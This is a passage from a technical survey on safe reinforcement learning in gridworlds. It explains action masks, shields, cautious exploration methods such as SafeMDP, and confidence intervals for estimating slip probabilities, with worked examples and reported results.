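The mask is easy to forget in the update because leaving it out there causes no violations. The agent never takes a blocked action, so the Q-value for that action keeps its starting value. If all Q-values in the example grid start at zero, the one for stepping south from D2 into the lava stays at 0. Every move the agent makes gives a reward of −1, so 0 becomes the highest Q-value for D2. An unmasked maximum then values D2 at 0 instead of −6, and the error spreads to the neighbouring cells. The table shows some Q-values after they have settled.

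| Move | Masked maximum | Unmasked maximum |
|---|---|---|
| North from E1 | −8 | −2 |
| South from E1, into the wall | −9 | −1 |
| East from D1 | −7 | −1 |
| East from D6, towards the goal | −2 | −2 |
| West from D6, away from the goal | −4 | −1 |

With the masked maximum, the agent leaves E1 to the north and walks along row D to the goal. With the unmasked maximum, the agent rates pushing against the wall at E1 above leaving, so it moves on only when it explores. If it gets as far as D6, it turns back. Counting only falls into lava would not reveal the error.

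In a table, the designer can prevent this by setting the blocked entries to minus infinity at the start. A neural network has no separate entries, and its estimates for blocked actions are untested, so the program has to apply the next state's mask at every update. If the algorithm learns from stored experience, the program must store that mask with each move or recompute it.

Gymnasium's code for the Taxi grid uses the mask in all three places, but two details would need to change before it could be used for safety. First, if the mask allows no actions when the agent is looking for the best one, the code picks at random from all actions, which is harmless in a taxi game but not beside lava. Second, the code skips the update after the last move of an episode. Because entering lava ends the episode, an unmasked agent running this code in the example grid would never record the −100 reward.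 The value of that move would stay at 0, and the agent would keep choosing it. The usual update for a final move sets the target to the reward alone.

### Masked policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the agent's action probabilities directly. The network outputs a score for each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of these exponentials.

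At B6, just below the lava at A6, the mask blocks north. Suppose the scores for north, east, south and west are 2, 1, 0 and 0. Without a mask, the probabilities are 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. To apply the mask, the program replaces the score for north with a large negative number, such as −10⁸, before the softmax. The probability of north becomes zero, and the others become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

The program must use the same mask when it updates the network. The basic update raises the score of the chosen action by 1 minus its probability and lowers every other score by that action's probability, with all changes multiplied by the return. If the agent went east, the changes per unit of return are:

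- with the mask: (0, 0.42, −0.21, −0.21)
- without the mask: (−0.61, 0.78, −0.08, −0.08)

Suppose all three allowed moves lead to a return of 1, so none is better than the others. The masked changes average to zero over the agent's choices. The unmasked changes average (−0.61, 0.35, 0.13, 0.13), so they keep shifting the scores.

Leaving out the mask when recalculating probabilities also distorts the ratio that PPO uses to limit each update. PPO divides an action's new probability by its old one and typically treats a result outside 0.8 to 1.2 as too large a change. If the program stored the probability of east as 0.58 and then recalculated it without the mask as 0.22, the ratio would be about 0.4 before the policy had changed.

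Huang and Ontañón proved that the masked update is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. In any state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, so the program can still differentiate the probabilities.

### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

In an early test of these choices, Huang and Ontañón (2020) used PPO to train agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game. They used four map sizes and ran each setting four times. The chance that a randomly chosen cell contains a unit the agent can command is one in eight on the smallest map and one in 288 on the largest. The table gives the average return at the end of training. The penalty column is for a penalty of 0.01, which did at least as well as the larger penalties on every map.

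| Map | Penalty for invalid commands | Mask | Mask missing from the update | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

The penalty worked only on the smallest map. On the larger maps, the penalized agents rarely earned any reward, while the masked agents found their first reward within the first 0.08% of training.

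Leaving the mask out of the update did less harm than the theory might suggest. On the smallest map, agents trained this way learned to harvest extra resources on the far side. But their policies changed much more between updates, and on the largest map they needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for agents with the full mask. Huang and Ontañón warn that such large changes could hurt performance on harder tasks.

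### Removing the mask after training

On the two largest maps, removing the mask cut the return by more than half. On the 16×16 map, the agents made an average of 165 invalid unit selections per episode of at most 200 steps. Huang and Ontañón concluded that the agents could still behave usefully to some extent, since on the larger maps they did far better than agents trained with penalties. If the mask had been there to block unsafe actions, a single such mistake after its removal could destroy the robot.

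The masked update never directly changes the score for north at B6, so the agent doesn't learn that north is dangerous. If that score is still 2 when the designer removes the mask, the agent will step into the lava 61% of the time.

Zabounidis and colleagues found a similar effect in Craftax and MiniHack, two grid-based adventure games, where agents trained with correct masks performed very poorly without them. To fix this, they trained the network to predict which actions are valid while the agent still used the true mask. The training gave more weight to prediction errors that would change the agent's behaviour most. At test time, the agent scored 43.2 with the predicted mask, compared with 43.9 with the true one. But a predicted mask can be wrong, so the agent is no longer guaranteed to stay safe.

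Training without a mask from the start has a different drawback. In the example grid, moving south is disastrous from D2 to D6 but is the last step to the goal from D7. An unmasked agent learns to avoid south along row D. Because one network produces the scores for every cell, the agent may also become less likely to go south at D7 before it has ever been there. Zabounidis and colleagues call this valid action suppression. For policies whose scores are linear in a set of shared features, they prove that the probability of such an action on the first visit is at most

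e^(−K) / n,

where n is the number of actions and K measures how much earlier updates have suppressed the action. With four actions and K = 3, the agent would go south at D7 no more than about 1% of the time. A mask prevents this because the updates along row D leave the score for south alone.

Penalizing blocked actions during training may not prepare the agent for losing the mask either. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in a grid version of Snake. With the shield off, agents trained with it did worse than agents trained without it, even if the shielded agents had received a penalty of 100 for each blocked action.

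Carr and colleagues suggest fading the shield out instead of switching it off all at once. At each step, the program applies the shield with a probability that falls over time, so the agent sometimes takes an action the shield would have blocked and learns from the negative reward. This requires real violations. They propose it for shields that are too cautious, where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical. If the harm is irreversible, the mask should stay on for as long as the agent operates.

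Adding a mask only after training also causes problems. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares shielding during training with shielding only afterward, in systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches. Agents trained under a shield learned a nearly optimal strategy within the shield's limits. Agents that received the shield only after training had sometimes learned an unsafe strategy, which the shield's corrections then disrupted. The paper also tests agents trained without a shield but with penalties from 0 to 1,000 for each violation. Higher penalties made these agents safer but did not guarantee safety.

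The cause is much the same as with the unmasked maximum in Q-learning. An agent trained without a mask values each state as if it could take every action there, including those the mask will later block.

### Replacing and projecting unsafe actions

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish two ways for a post-shield to correct an unsafe choice. In replacement, the shield substitutes a safe action, which may be random or a fixed fallback such as braking; in projection, it substitutes the safe action closest to the agent's choice. Projection suits actions such as steering angles, where a small correction may be enough. It is harder to apply in a gridworld, where neither east nor west is obviously closer to north.

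The methods lead to different behaviour even when the network's scores are the same. The table shows how often the agent at B6 would make each move with the scores above. The fallback here is south, away from the lava.

| Method | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Mask | 0 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Random safe replacement | 0 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
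| Fixed fallback, south | 0 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.08 |

The mask preserves the relative probabilities the network gives the safe moves. Random replacement makes these probabilities more even, which increases exploration but makes less use of what the agent has learned. The fixed fallback makes south the most common move even though the network gave it a low score.

### Which action to record after a correction

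Suppose the agent at B6 chooses north and the shield sends it south to C6, for a reward of −1. If the program records that north led to C6, Q-learning will give north the same value as south. The agent then has no reason to stop choosing north, and the shield has to keep correcting it. The program can discourage the agent from choosing north by subtracting a penalty from the reward it records for that action.

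Alternatively, the program can record south, the move the agent actually made. This record is accurate, and Q-learning can use it because it can learn from any action, regardless of how the action was chosen. It is less suitable for PPO, which assumes that its data come from the current policy. With the fixed fallback, 69% of the recorded moves at B6 would be south, although the network chooses south only 8% of the time.

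Krasowski and colleagues recommend recording the agent's original choice with a penalty where possible, and recording the executed action only with algorithms that can learn from other policies' behaviour. A program can also record both. If the agent chose north but moved south, the program records north with a penalty and south with its real reward. With a mask over a fixed list of actions, the chosen and executed actions are always the same, so the designer doesn't have to decide which to record.

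Penalties for corrections gave the best results in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, but in Alshiekh and colleagues' 15×9 grid, the only agent to find the best path had no such penalty. A designer should therefore try training both with and without a penalty.

### The pendulum and quadrotor benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a four-rotor drone. They used five learning algorithms, with ten runs of each. Two of the algorithms, deep Q-learning and a version of PPO, chose from a fixed list of actions, while the other three could choose any value within a range.

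All three safety methods prevented every violation, while the unprotected agents still committed some after training. On the quadrotor, the harder task, random safe replacement earned the most reward on average. Penalizing each correction improved the results of both replacement and projection. Small numerical errors sometimes prevented projection from finding a safe action, and it then needed a backup. Projection also tended to choose actions at the edge of the safe set, which often left the agent few safe actions on the next step.

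This ranking may not apply to gridworlds. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues' mask could represent the safe set only as a box centred on the middle of the full range, so it had to leave out some safe actions when the real safe set had another shape. A grid mask lists each action separately, so it can represent any safe set. The researchers also say that masking is easy to implement and performs well with a fixed list of actions.

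*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski et al., 2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, supports this explanation. It introduces three masks that can represent more complex shapes and compares them with random replacement, using PPO. The task most like a gridworld was Seeker, in which the agent has to get around a circular obstacle to reach a goal. Replacement had an average return of −60.2 there, compared with between −20.5 and 18.6 for the masks. On two quadrotor tasks, masking and replacement performed about equally well. On a walking robot with a power limit, the two masks tested had average returns of 1,942 and 1,444, compared with 235 for replacement.

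Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking has an advantage when the share of actions that are safe is not too small. That share was about 70% in Seeker and 25% to 28% in the quadrotor tasks. In the example grid it is 88%, which would favour masking. But masking also did much better with the walking robot, where the power limit allowed only about 8% of actions, so the share of safe actions can't fully explain the advantage.

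### Shielded training in MiniGridSafe

Until recently, a researcher who wanted to train under a computed mask had to connect the verification tool to the learning program by hand. Pranger and Könighofer released TempestPy in June 2026 to automate this. It is a Python library that links their shield tool, Tempest, to the Gymnasium interface. For a MiniGridSafe grid, the process has three steps:

1. The grid writes out its own formal model.
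2. TempestPy calculates the risk of every action in every state and stores the results. The user then sets a single safety threshold, which TempestPy compares with the risk of each action.
3. A wrapper around the environment gives the learning algorithm a new mask at every step.

Because the library stores the risks, a designer can try several thresholds without recalculating them. Pranger and Könighofer used a version of PPO that accepts masks. For algorithms that don't accept masks, TempestPy has a post-shield wrapper that replaces unsafe actions. The user chooses the replacement rule, such as taking the action with the lowest risk or the safe action with the highest Q-value. Pranger and Könighofer warn that these replacements may bias what the agent learns.

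The results are averages over five runs for each setting. On the slippery cliff, agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 rarely fell into the lava, while unshielded agents kept falling in. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a fall, so the unshielded agents had only a weak incentive to fall less often. An agent that falls in one of every 20 episodes and reaches the goal in the rest still averages 0.9, compared with 1 for an agent that never falls.

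On the grid with a patrolling adversary, the threshold was 0, and the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 for each step. Here the unshielded agents' rewards stayed low. The shield made the task easier as well as safer, because the agent no longer had to learn to avoid the adversary.

These conditions favoured the shield because its model came directly from the grid and the shield stayed on throughout training. The unshielded agents trained with only one size of penalty, so the results don't show whether a larger penalty would have reduced their violations.

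### Masks written in text

Language models choose actions by writing text, so a program can state the mask in the prompt. In *VAM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this "verbalized action masking" on chess with two small language models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The prompt contains the position, the legal moves and a list of allowed moves, and the model must answer with one move from that list. A program checks the answer, and if the move is not on the list, the model receives a fixed penalty and the attempt ends.

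The mask is meant to improve exploration. The training method samples eight answers to each prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards, which come from the chess engine Stockfish. If all eight answers are the same move, the model learns nothing about which moves are better. So if none of the eight is the move Stockfish rates highest, the program removes the moves already tried from the list and prompts the model again, for up to four rounds. For example, if a position has 30 legal moves and the model tries three different moves in the first round, 27 remain for the second.

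Both models solved more of the 10,000 chess puzzles in the test after this training than after the same kind of training without the shrinking list. The smaller model trained with the list solved more than the larger one trained without it. Both models also made better moves in full games against a weak version of Stockfish. Training on a fixed set of positions worked better for puzzles, while training on positions from games against the engine worked better for full games.

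These results show the benefit of removing moves the model has already tried, but not how reliably it follows the list. Unlike a mask on the scores, a mask in the prompt doesn't set the probability of a forbidden move to zero, so if a prompt listed north, south and west as the allowed moves at E1, the model could still answer "east". To keep the agent out of the lava, the program would have to check each answer before executing it and substitute a safe move if the answer was not allowed.

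## Extending a known safe region by cautious exploration

When nobody knows which states are unsafe or where each move leads, a program can't compute the mask in advance, so the agent has to learn this safely as it explores.

### Why the agent needs prior knowledge

Suppose the agent at E1 has never moved east, and nothing it has observed elsewhere bears on what lies there. If two grids differ only in that E2 is floor in one and lava in the other, the agent receives the same observations in both until it moves east, so it must behave the same way in both. If it would eventually try the move on the harmless grid, it would also try it on the other grid and fall. Choosing at random doesn't help, because an agent with probability p of ever trying the move on the harmless grid has the same probability of falling on the other.

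To guarantee safety in both grids, the agent must therefore never go east, whatever learning algorithm it uses. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, likewise describe safe exploration without any prior knowledge as impossible.

The argument fails only if the agent knows something that rules out the second grid. The agent needs a starting region it knows is safe, or even its first move is a risk. To leave that region safely, it must also be able to use its observations to predict which unobserved cells are safe. For example, nearby cells may be similar, as on a slope that steepens gradually, or the agent may know that two distant places work alike. Most methods also require a way back to the safe region, so that the agent can't get stuck in a new cell.

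### How SafeMDP works

SafeMDP, an algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, assumes that the agent knows where every move leads and that moves never fail. But it doesn't know which cells are safe. Each cell s has a safety value g(s), such as how level the ground is, and the constraint is g(s) ≥ h, where h is the required minimum. The agent can measure g, with some noise, in the cells it visits.

The algorithm estimates g everywhere else with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value at every cell from measurements at some of them. For each cell it gives an estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s), which is small near the measurements and large far from them. The true value should lie in the interval

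μ(s) ± √β · σ(s),

where a larger β makes the interval wider and the agent more cautious. After each measurement the algorithm keeps only the part of the interval that agrees with all earlier ones. The lower end of what remains is l(s).

SafeMDP also assumes that g changes by at most L from one cell to the next. In each round, it adds a cell s to the safe region if s meets three conditions:

1. **Safe:** some cell s′ already in the region has l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between the cells.
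2. **Reachable:** the agent can get to s in one move from the region.
3. **Returnable:** the agent can get back from s to the region through cells that meet the first condition.

The algorithm then finds the cells in the safe region at which a favourable measurement could certify a new cell as safe. It sends the agent along the shortest safe path to the one with the widest interval to take a measurement. It stops when the intervals at all these cells are narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

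The mask allows any move that ends inside the region, so it allows more moves as the region grows. SafeMDP's return condition makes this mask stricter than the never-enter mask. It keeps the agent out of a safe room with no exit, which the never-enter mask would let it enter.

### A worked example

Suppose the agent measures a safety value of exactly 0.8, the required minimum is 0.2, and the value changes by at most 0.3 per cell. The value is then at least 0.5 one step away and at least 0.2 two steps away, which just meets the minimum. Three steps away, it could be as low as −0.1. The agent can therefore certify cells up to two steps away, though the reachability condition delays entry to the farther cells by one round. If noise reduced the lower bound at the measured cell to 0.7, the agent could certify only the cells one step away.

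The next table follows an agent along a corridor, again with exact measurements.

| Cell | True value | Guaranteed minimum before the visit | Does the agent enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | Known to be safe | Starts here |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.5, from cell 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.4, from cell 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.2, from cell 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.0, from cell 3 | No |

Cell 4 is safe, but the agent can't establish this without entering it. No algorithm with the same information could certify cell 4 either.

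### The guarantee and the Mars test

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state. With the same probability, after finitely many measurements it has found every cell that any algorithm could certify as safe, to accuracy ε, from the same start. They prove safety by induction. If the intervals are correct and g changes by at most L per cell, every cell that passes the first condition meets the minimum.

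The proof needs very wide intervals. It sets

β = 2B + 300 · I · log³(t/δ),

where B limits how irregular g can be, t is the number of measurements and I is the most information that t measurements could provide. With δ = 0.05 and t = 100, the interval would extend more than 360 standard deviations in each direction even if I were only 1. In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, which gives about 1.4 standard deviations. The experiment therefore tests the method without the protection of the theorem.

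The experiment simulated a rover on a real height map of Mars, covering 120 by 70 metres in one-metre cells. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the researchers set the limit at 25° to be cautious. Safety depended on the direction of travel, since the rover could go down slopes it couldn't climb. The map included a steep hill and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without an unsafe move. A version that measured the most uncertain safe move, whether or not it could extend the region, was also safe but covered only a small part of the area. A version without the return condition soon got stuck. An explorer that ignored the slope limit and one that moved at random both eventually attempted unsafe moves. The researchers had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good coverage, and this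 tuning would be harder on unmapped terrain.

### How certain the way back must be

SafeMDP requires a return path that is safe with high confidence, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel require only a chosen probability of returning home. To define that probability, they suppose that the agent is recalled at a random time. Its exploration policy is acceptable if a single return plan would then bring it home with at least the chosen probability, averaged over the agent's belief about the terrain.

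The return plan has to be a single plan because the agent may know that a way back exists without knowing where it is. If the way back is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the wrong choice is fatal, the agent has only a 50% chance of getting back.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether an acceptable policy exists is NP-hard, which generally makes exact solutions impractical on large problems. Their algorithm instead enforces a stricter condition that is easier to check. It plans with the average of the possible terrains and subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what a move will do. The resulting policy is still safe at the chosen level, but the agent may explore less than it safely could.

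In their gridworld, each cell has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the neighbouring cells. In one layout, a move east has an 80% chance of being safe, because one of the five possible heights of an unseen cell would block the way back. An agent that must be certain of returning does not make the move, while one that requires a low enough probability of returning goes east and explores more.

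On randomly generated grids, the safety constraint increased the share of cells the agent saw. Ordinary exploration methods assume the agent can always return, so it drops into pits and stays there for the rest of the run. The same thing happened in a simulation of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars over 15,000 steps. The second column of the table measures how much the agent reduced its uncertainty about the terrain.

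| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover quickly got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with the average terrain but left out the penalty did as badly, even when the required chance of not losing the rover was 0.98. The rover did best with a requirement of 0.70, but that allows up to a 30% chance of losing it. The planner also has to solve a large optimization problem at every step. Turchetta and colleagues avoid this by estimating safety and working out where the agent can go separately.

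### Slippery ground and cheaper estimates

Two recent methods keep SafeMDP's three conditions and address its practical limits. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the conditions to moves that can fail with known probabilities. Before the agent heads for a new cell, every cell where it might land has to be safe and allow return. A cell allows return if the agent has an action there that can't take it out of the certified area and has some chance of bringing it closer to home. The algorithm repeats this check until it has removed every cell from which a series of failed moves could strand the agent.

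Shinde and colleagues tested the method in 80 trials on eight maps. A move went in the intended direction only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally to one side or the other. Their agent reached the goal in every trial without violating the constraint. An agent that checked only the intended cell violated it in 65% of trials.

The results were weaker when the agent could be at any position instead of on a grid. The violation rate was 6.8%, compared with 49.8% for the simpler method. Shinde and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to poor settings for the Gaussian process. This version also doesn't guarantee the agent a way back. When Shinde and colleagues let the agent narrow its confidence intervals each time it ran out of places to explore, its success rate rose from 70% to 88%, but its violation rate also rose, to 9.9%.

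The other limit is computing time, because the work needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement changes only the running totals of the cells around it, so an update takes the same time however long the agent has been exploring.

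Averaging over neighbours introduces an error that more data can't remove, because the neighbours' true values differ. With the settings used for the 20×20 grid, the formula gives a margin of error of about 0.33 after one measurement near a cell and 0.10 after 100, and the margin never falls below 0.08. With these wider margins, the agent needs more steps to certify the same area.

On a 40×40 map of Martian terrain, the new method finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time with no violations, while an earlier method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that the new method takes more steps. It therefore suits a rover with a weak processor, but not one whose steps are slow or use scarce power.

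### Learning from analogies

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) studies nearly the opposite problem from SafeMDP. The agent knows which actions are immediately dangerous but not where its moves lead, and the moves can fail at random. In the example grid, the agent would know that A6 is lava but not that the conveyor leads there.

The agent also has a list of analogies, which specify how similar the outcomes of two actions in different places are. Roderick and colleagues compare the use of analogies to a tightrope walker practising on a low rope before crossing a high one. Suppose the example grid had a second conveyor belt that ended on dry floor inside the starting region, and the agent knew that the two belts worked alike. It could ride the harmless belt, learn that the belt moves it east whatever it does, and conclude that it must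 stay off A3.

Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) maintains a closed set of safe state-action pairs, meaning that every possible outcome of every action in the set is a state where the agent has another action in the set. The never-enter mask has the same property, but ASE has to learn the possible outcomes by counting them. It adds an action at the edge of the set only when it has also established a safe route back.

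Counting observed outcomes can't rule out one that is arbitrarily rare, so the agent must know a minimum probability τ for any outcome that can happen. If τ is 0.1, the chance that a possible slip never appears in 100 tries is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. The same minimum makes analogies between actions reliable, because if the outcome probabilities of two actions differ by less than τ in total, neither action can have an outcome that is impossible for the other.

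To save effort, ASE first plans the best route to the goal under optimistic assumptions. If it can't yet show that the route is safe, it practises only the actions that would help determine whether it is. Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and makes only a limited number of choices clearly worse than the best safe policy.

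The researchers tested ASE on a grid of five islands surrounded by dangerous cells, where the agent can jump between islands. They treated actions as analogous if they were the same move made from nearby cells. ASE never entered an unsafe state. Three explorers used the same analogies without safety rules and did enter unsafe states: an average of 85 for an algorithm that concentrates on promising routes, 5,016 for one that tries everything, and 915 for the third. ASE also took far fewer poor steps than safe versions of the less selective explorers. The researchers supplied correct analogies, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when two places only look alike.

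### Taking a danger detector to a new grid

*A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta, 2024) uses similarity between whole grids. The agent first practises on a 10×10 grid with one moving obstacle, where collisions do no harm. The program records the situations that led to a collision within two steps. It then trains a classifier to recognize them from the distance to the obstacle and the directions of the agent and the obstacle. The classifier was right 92% of the time.

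The agent then learns new tasks on three 15×15 grids. When the classifier detects danger, a hand-written safe policy takes over and makes the agent wait or move out of the obstacle's path. The table shows the share of 2,000 training episodes that ended in a collision, averaged over 20 runs. SARSA is a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next.

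| Algorithm | Task | Ordinary exploration | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% |
| Q-learning | 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Q-learning | 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% |
| SARSA | 1 | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| SARSA | 2 | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| SARSA | 3 | 9.2% | 2.7% |

The detector prevented most collisions, and the agents reached the goal more often. But a collision rate of 6.2% is still about 124 collisions in 2,000 episodes. The comparison favours the detector, because only the safe policy could make the agent wait, and the table omits collisions during practice. Entezami and colleagues advise against relying on the method alone in highly sensitive areas such as medicine.

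Other recent work also accepts some violations. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trains a model on the agent's own experience to predict how many steps away the nearest danger is, and tests it on Island Navigation. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) reports that, in grids with rivers of lava, its agent explored more than an earlier, stricter agent but entered unsafe states more often. The stricter agent stayed in a small safe area.

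### A sudden cliff edge

The lava in the example grid has a sharp edge, which is the hardest case for a method that relies on gradual change. Suppose the safety value is 1 on floor and 0 in lava, and the required minimum is 0.5. If the designer assumes a change of at most 0.3 per cell, the agent at D2 calculates that E2 has a value of at least 0.7. It then steps south into the lava, even though it followed the algorithm correctly. If the designer assumes the true maximum change of 1, the agent can infer only that cells neighboring a floor cell have a value of at least 0. It can't certify any new cell, so it never leaves E1.

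The agent needs a measurement that lets it detect the edge before reaching it, such as the distance reading in Island Navigation. With a required minimum of 1, SafeMDP's first condition is nearly the same as the simple distance mask for that grid, except that it also allows moves between shore cells that the agent has certified from further inland.

An agent can't fully determine from measurements how large a change to allow for. Murali and colleagues suggest that the maximum rate of change is easier to estimate from data than the smoothness measure that Gaussian-process methods use. But an agent that has seen only gentle slopes can't tell whether the next cell continues the slope or drops away. The argument about the two grids applies again, so the limit has to come from outside knowledge of the terrain.

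### Two separate safe regions

If a band of lava divides the floor in two, SafeMDP explores only the side where it starts. This is consistent with its guarantee, which covers only the cells the agent can reach safely, but it means the agent will never reach a goal on the other side. The return condition also excludes what Roderick and colleagues call "safe islands", which the agent could enter and stay in safely but not leave. This restriction makes sense while the agent is exploring, but not if the goal is on such an island and the agent doesn't need to return.

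The agent may be unable to cross a bridge even if every cell of it is safe. Suppose every cell of a long bridge has a safety value of 0.3, with the same minimum of 0.2 and maximum change of 0.3 as before. The agent might certify the first cell from the shore, but a measurement of 0.3 there guarantees only that the next cell's value is at least 0. That is below the minimum, so the agent has to stop.

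A designer who knows that both sides of a dangerous area are safe can include both in the starting region, but the agent still needs a safe way across. In Roderick and colleagues' island grid, the agent can practise jumps on safe ground and use analogies to establish that a jump across the danger will work. *GoSafe* (2021) tries robot controller settings far from the known safe ones, and switches to a proven backup setting when the robot reaches the edge of the states where a backup is known to work. This can find a separate group of safe settings, but it wouldn't get a gridworld agent across unknown ground, because the backup would turn the agent around at the edge.

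## Estimating unknown transition probabilities and updating the mask

A designer may know where the lava is and which cells each move could reach, but not how often moves slip. Without the slip probabilities, a program can't calculate the risk of an action, so it has to estimate them from the agent's past moves and recalculate the mask as more data comes in. SafeMDP dealt with the opposite problem, in which the agent knew where every move led but not which cells were safe.

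### Counts and point estimates

The program counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s, written N(s, a), and how many of those moves ended in s′, written N(s, a, s′). The simplest estimate of the transition probability is

P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a).

This is a point estimate, a single number that doesn't show how far off it might be. On the icy edge of the example grid, a move east from D2 has a 1% chance of sliding the agent into the lava. In 100 such moves, the chance of no slip is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If no slip occurs, the point estimate is 0, and a mask based on it allows the move under any risk threshold.

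A confidence interval gives a range instead. The designer chooses how often these ranges may miss the true probability, and the range narrows as the counts grow.

### The Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson intervals

Suppose the designer accepts a 5% chance that the true slip probability is above the interval and a 5% chance that it is below. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, says that the observed share of slips in n tries falls short of the true probability by c or more with a probability of at most e^(−2nc²). As *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) shows, setting this limit equal to the accepted error and solving for c gives the margin. For an error of 5%,

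c = √( ln(1/0.05) / 2n ).

With no slips in 1,000 tries, the margin is 0.039, so the slip probability could be as high as 3.9%. Leaving out the square root, an easy mistake when copying the formula, would reduce the margin to 0.15%, and the mask would allow moves without enough data to show they are safe.

The Clopper-Pearson interval starts from the opposite question, which is how large the slip probability p could be before the observed count became too unlikely. If there were no slips in 1,000 tries, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

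(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which is about 0.3%. Only this second bound can certify that the risk is below 1%. To reach 1% without a single slip, the agent needs 299 tries with Clopper-Pearson and 14,979 with Hoeffding.

| Slips observed | Point estimate | Hoeffding upper bound | Clopper-Pearson upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 0 | 12.2% | 3.0% |
| 0 in 1,000 | 0 | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| 6 in 600 | 1% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
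| 10 in 1,000 | 1% | 4.9% | 1.7% |

Both intervals are valid. Hoeffding's is wider because it works for any quantity with known limits and its margin is the same whether slips are rare or common. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, compare the intervals in use and find that Clopper-Pearson intervals are narrow when the probability is close to 0 or 1, which suits rare accidents. They also warn that several common intervals don't achieve their stated error rate on small samples. For example, the standard textbook interval has zero width when the sample contains no slips.

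On the icy edge, every slip during data collection is a fall into the lava. If the threshold is 2% and slips occur at their true rate of 1%, the agent can certify the move after about 600 tries and six falls using the Clopper-Pearson bound, or about 15,000 tries and 150 falls using the Hoeffding bound.

### Many moves, many updates

A mask depends on many intervals, so the designer has to divide the accepted error among them. The icy edge has ten uncertain moves, east and west from each of five cells. If the chance that any upper bound is too low must stay below 5%, each bound can have a 0.5% chance of being too low. The Clopper-Pearson bound for no slips in 1,000 tries then rises from 0.3% to 0.53%. With 10,000 uncertain moves it would be 1.2%, so the bound rises slowly as the grid gets larger.

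The program can save some of this error allowance by making fewer estimates. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that a move with one possible outcome needs no estimate, and a move with two needs only one, since the probabilities add up to 1. Combined with better intervals and other shortcuts, this cut the number of samples in their experiments by up to a factor of 100.

A program that recalculates its interval after every batch of data has many chances to be wrong, because each interval has a 5% chance of being too low. It then relaxes the mask when the data happens to look favourable. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove that, for some slip probabilities, a program that keeps recalculating standard intervals forever is certain to exclude the true value at some point. They found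 this mistake in most earlier work that estimates an MDP in repeated rounds.

One fix is to give each successive update a smaller share of the allowance, such as 6/(π²i²) for update i, since these shares add up to 1. The tenth update then gets about 0.6% of the allowance, and the bound for a single move with no slips in 1,000 tries becomes 0.81%. Kueffner and colleagues also develop confidence sequences, which are intervals designed to hold at all times at once. Their tool needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best method.

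As with ASE, counts alone can't rule out an outcome the agent has never seen, so the designer must supply either the list of possible outcomes or a minimum probability for each.

### Worst-case and best-case masks

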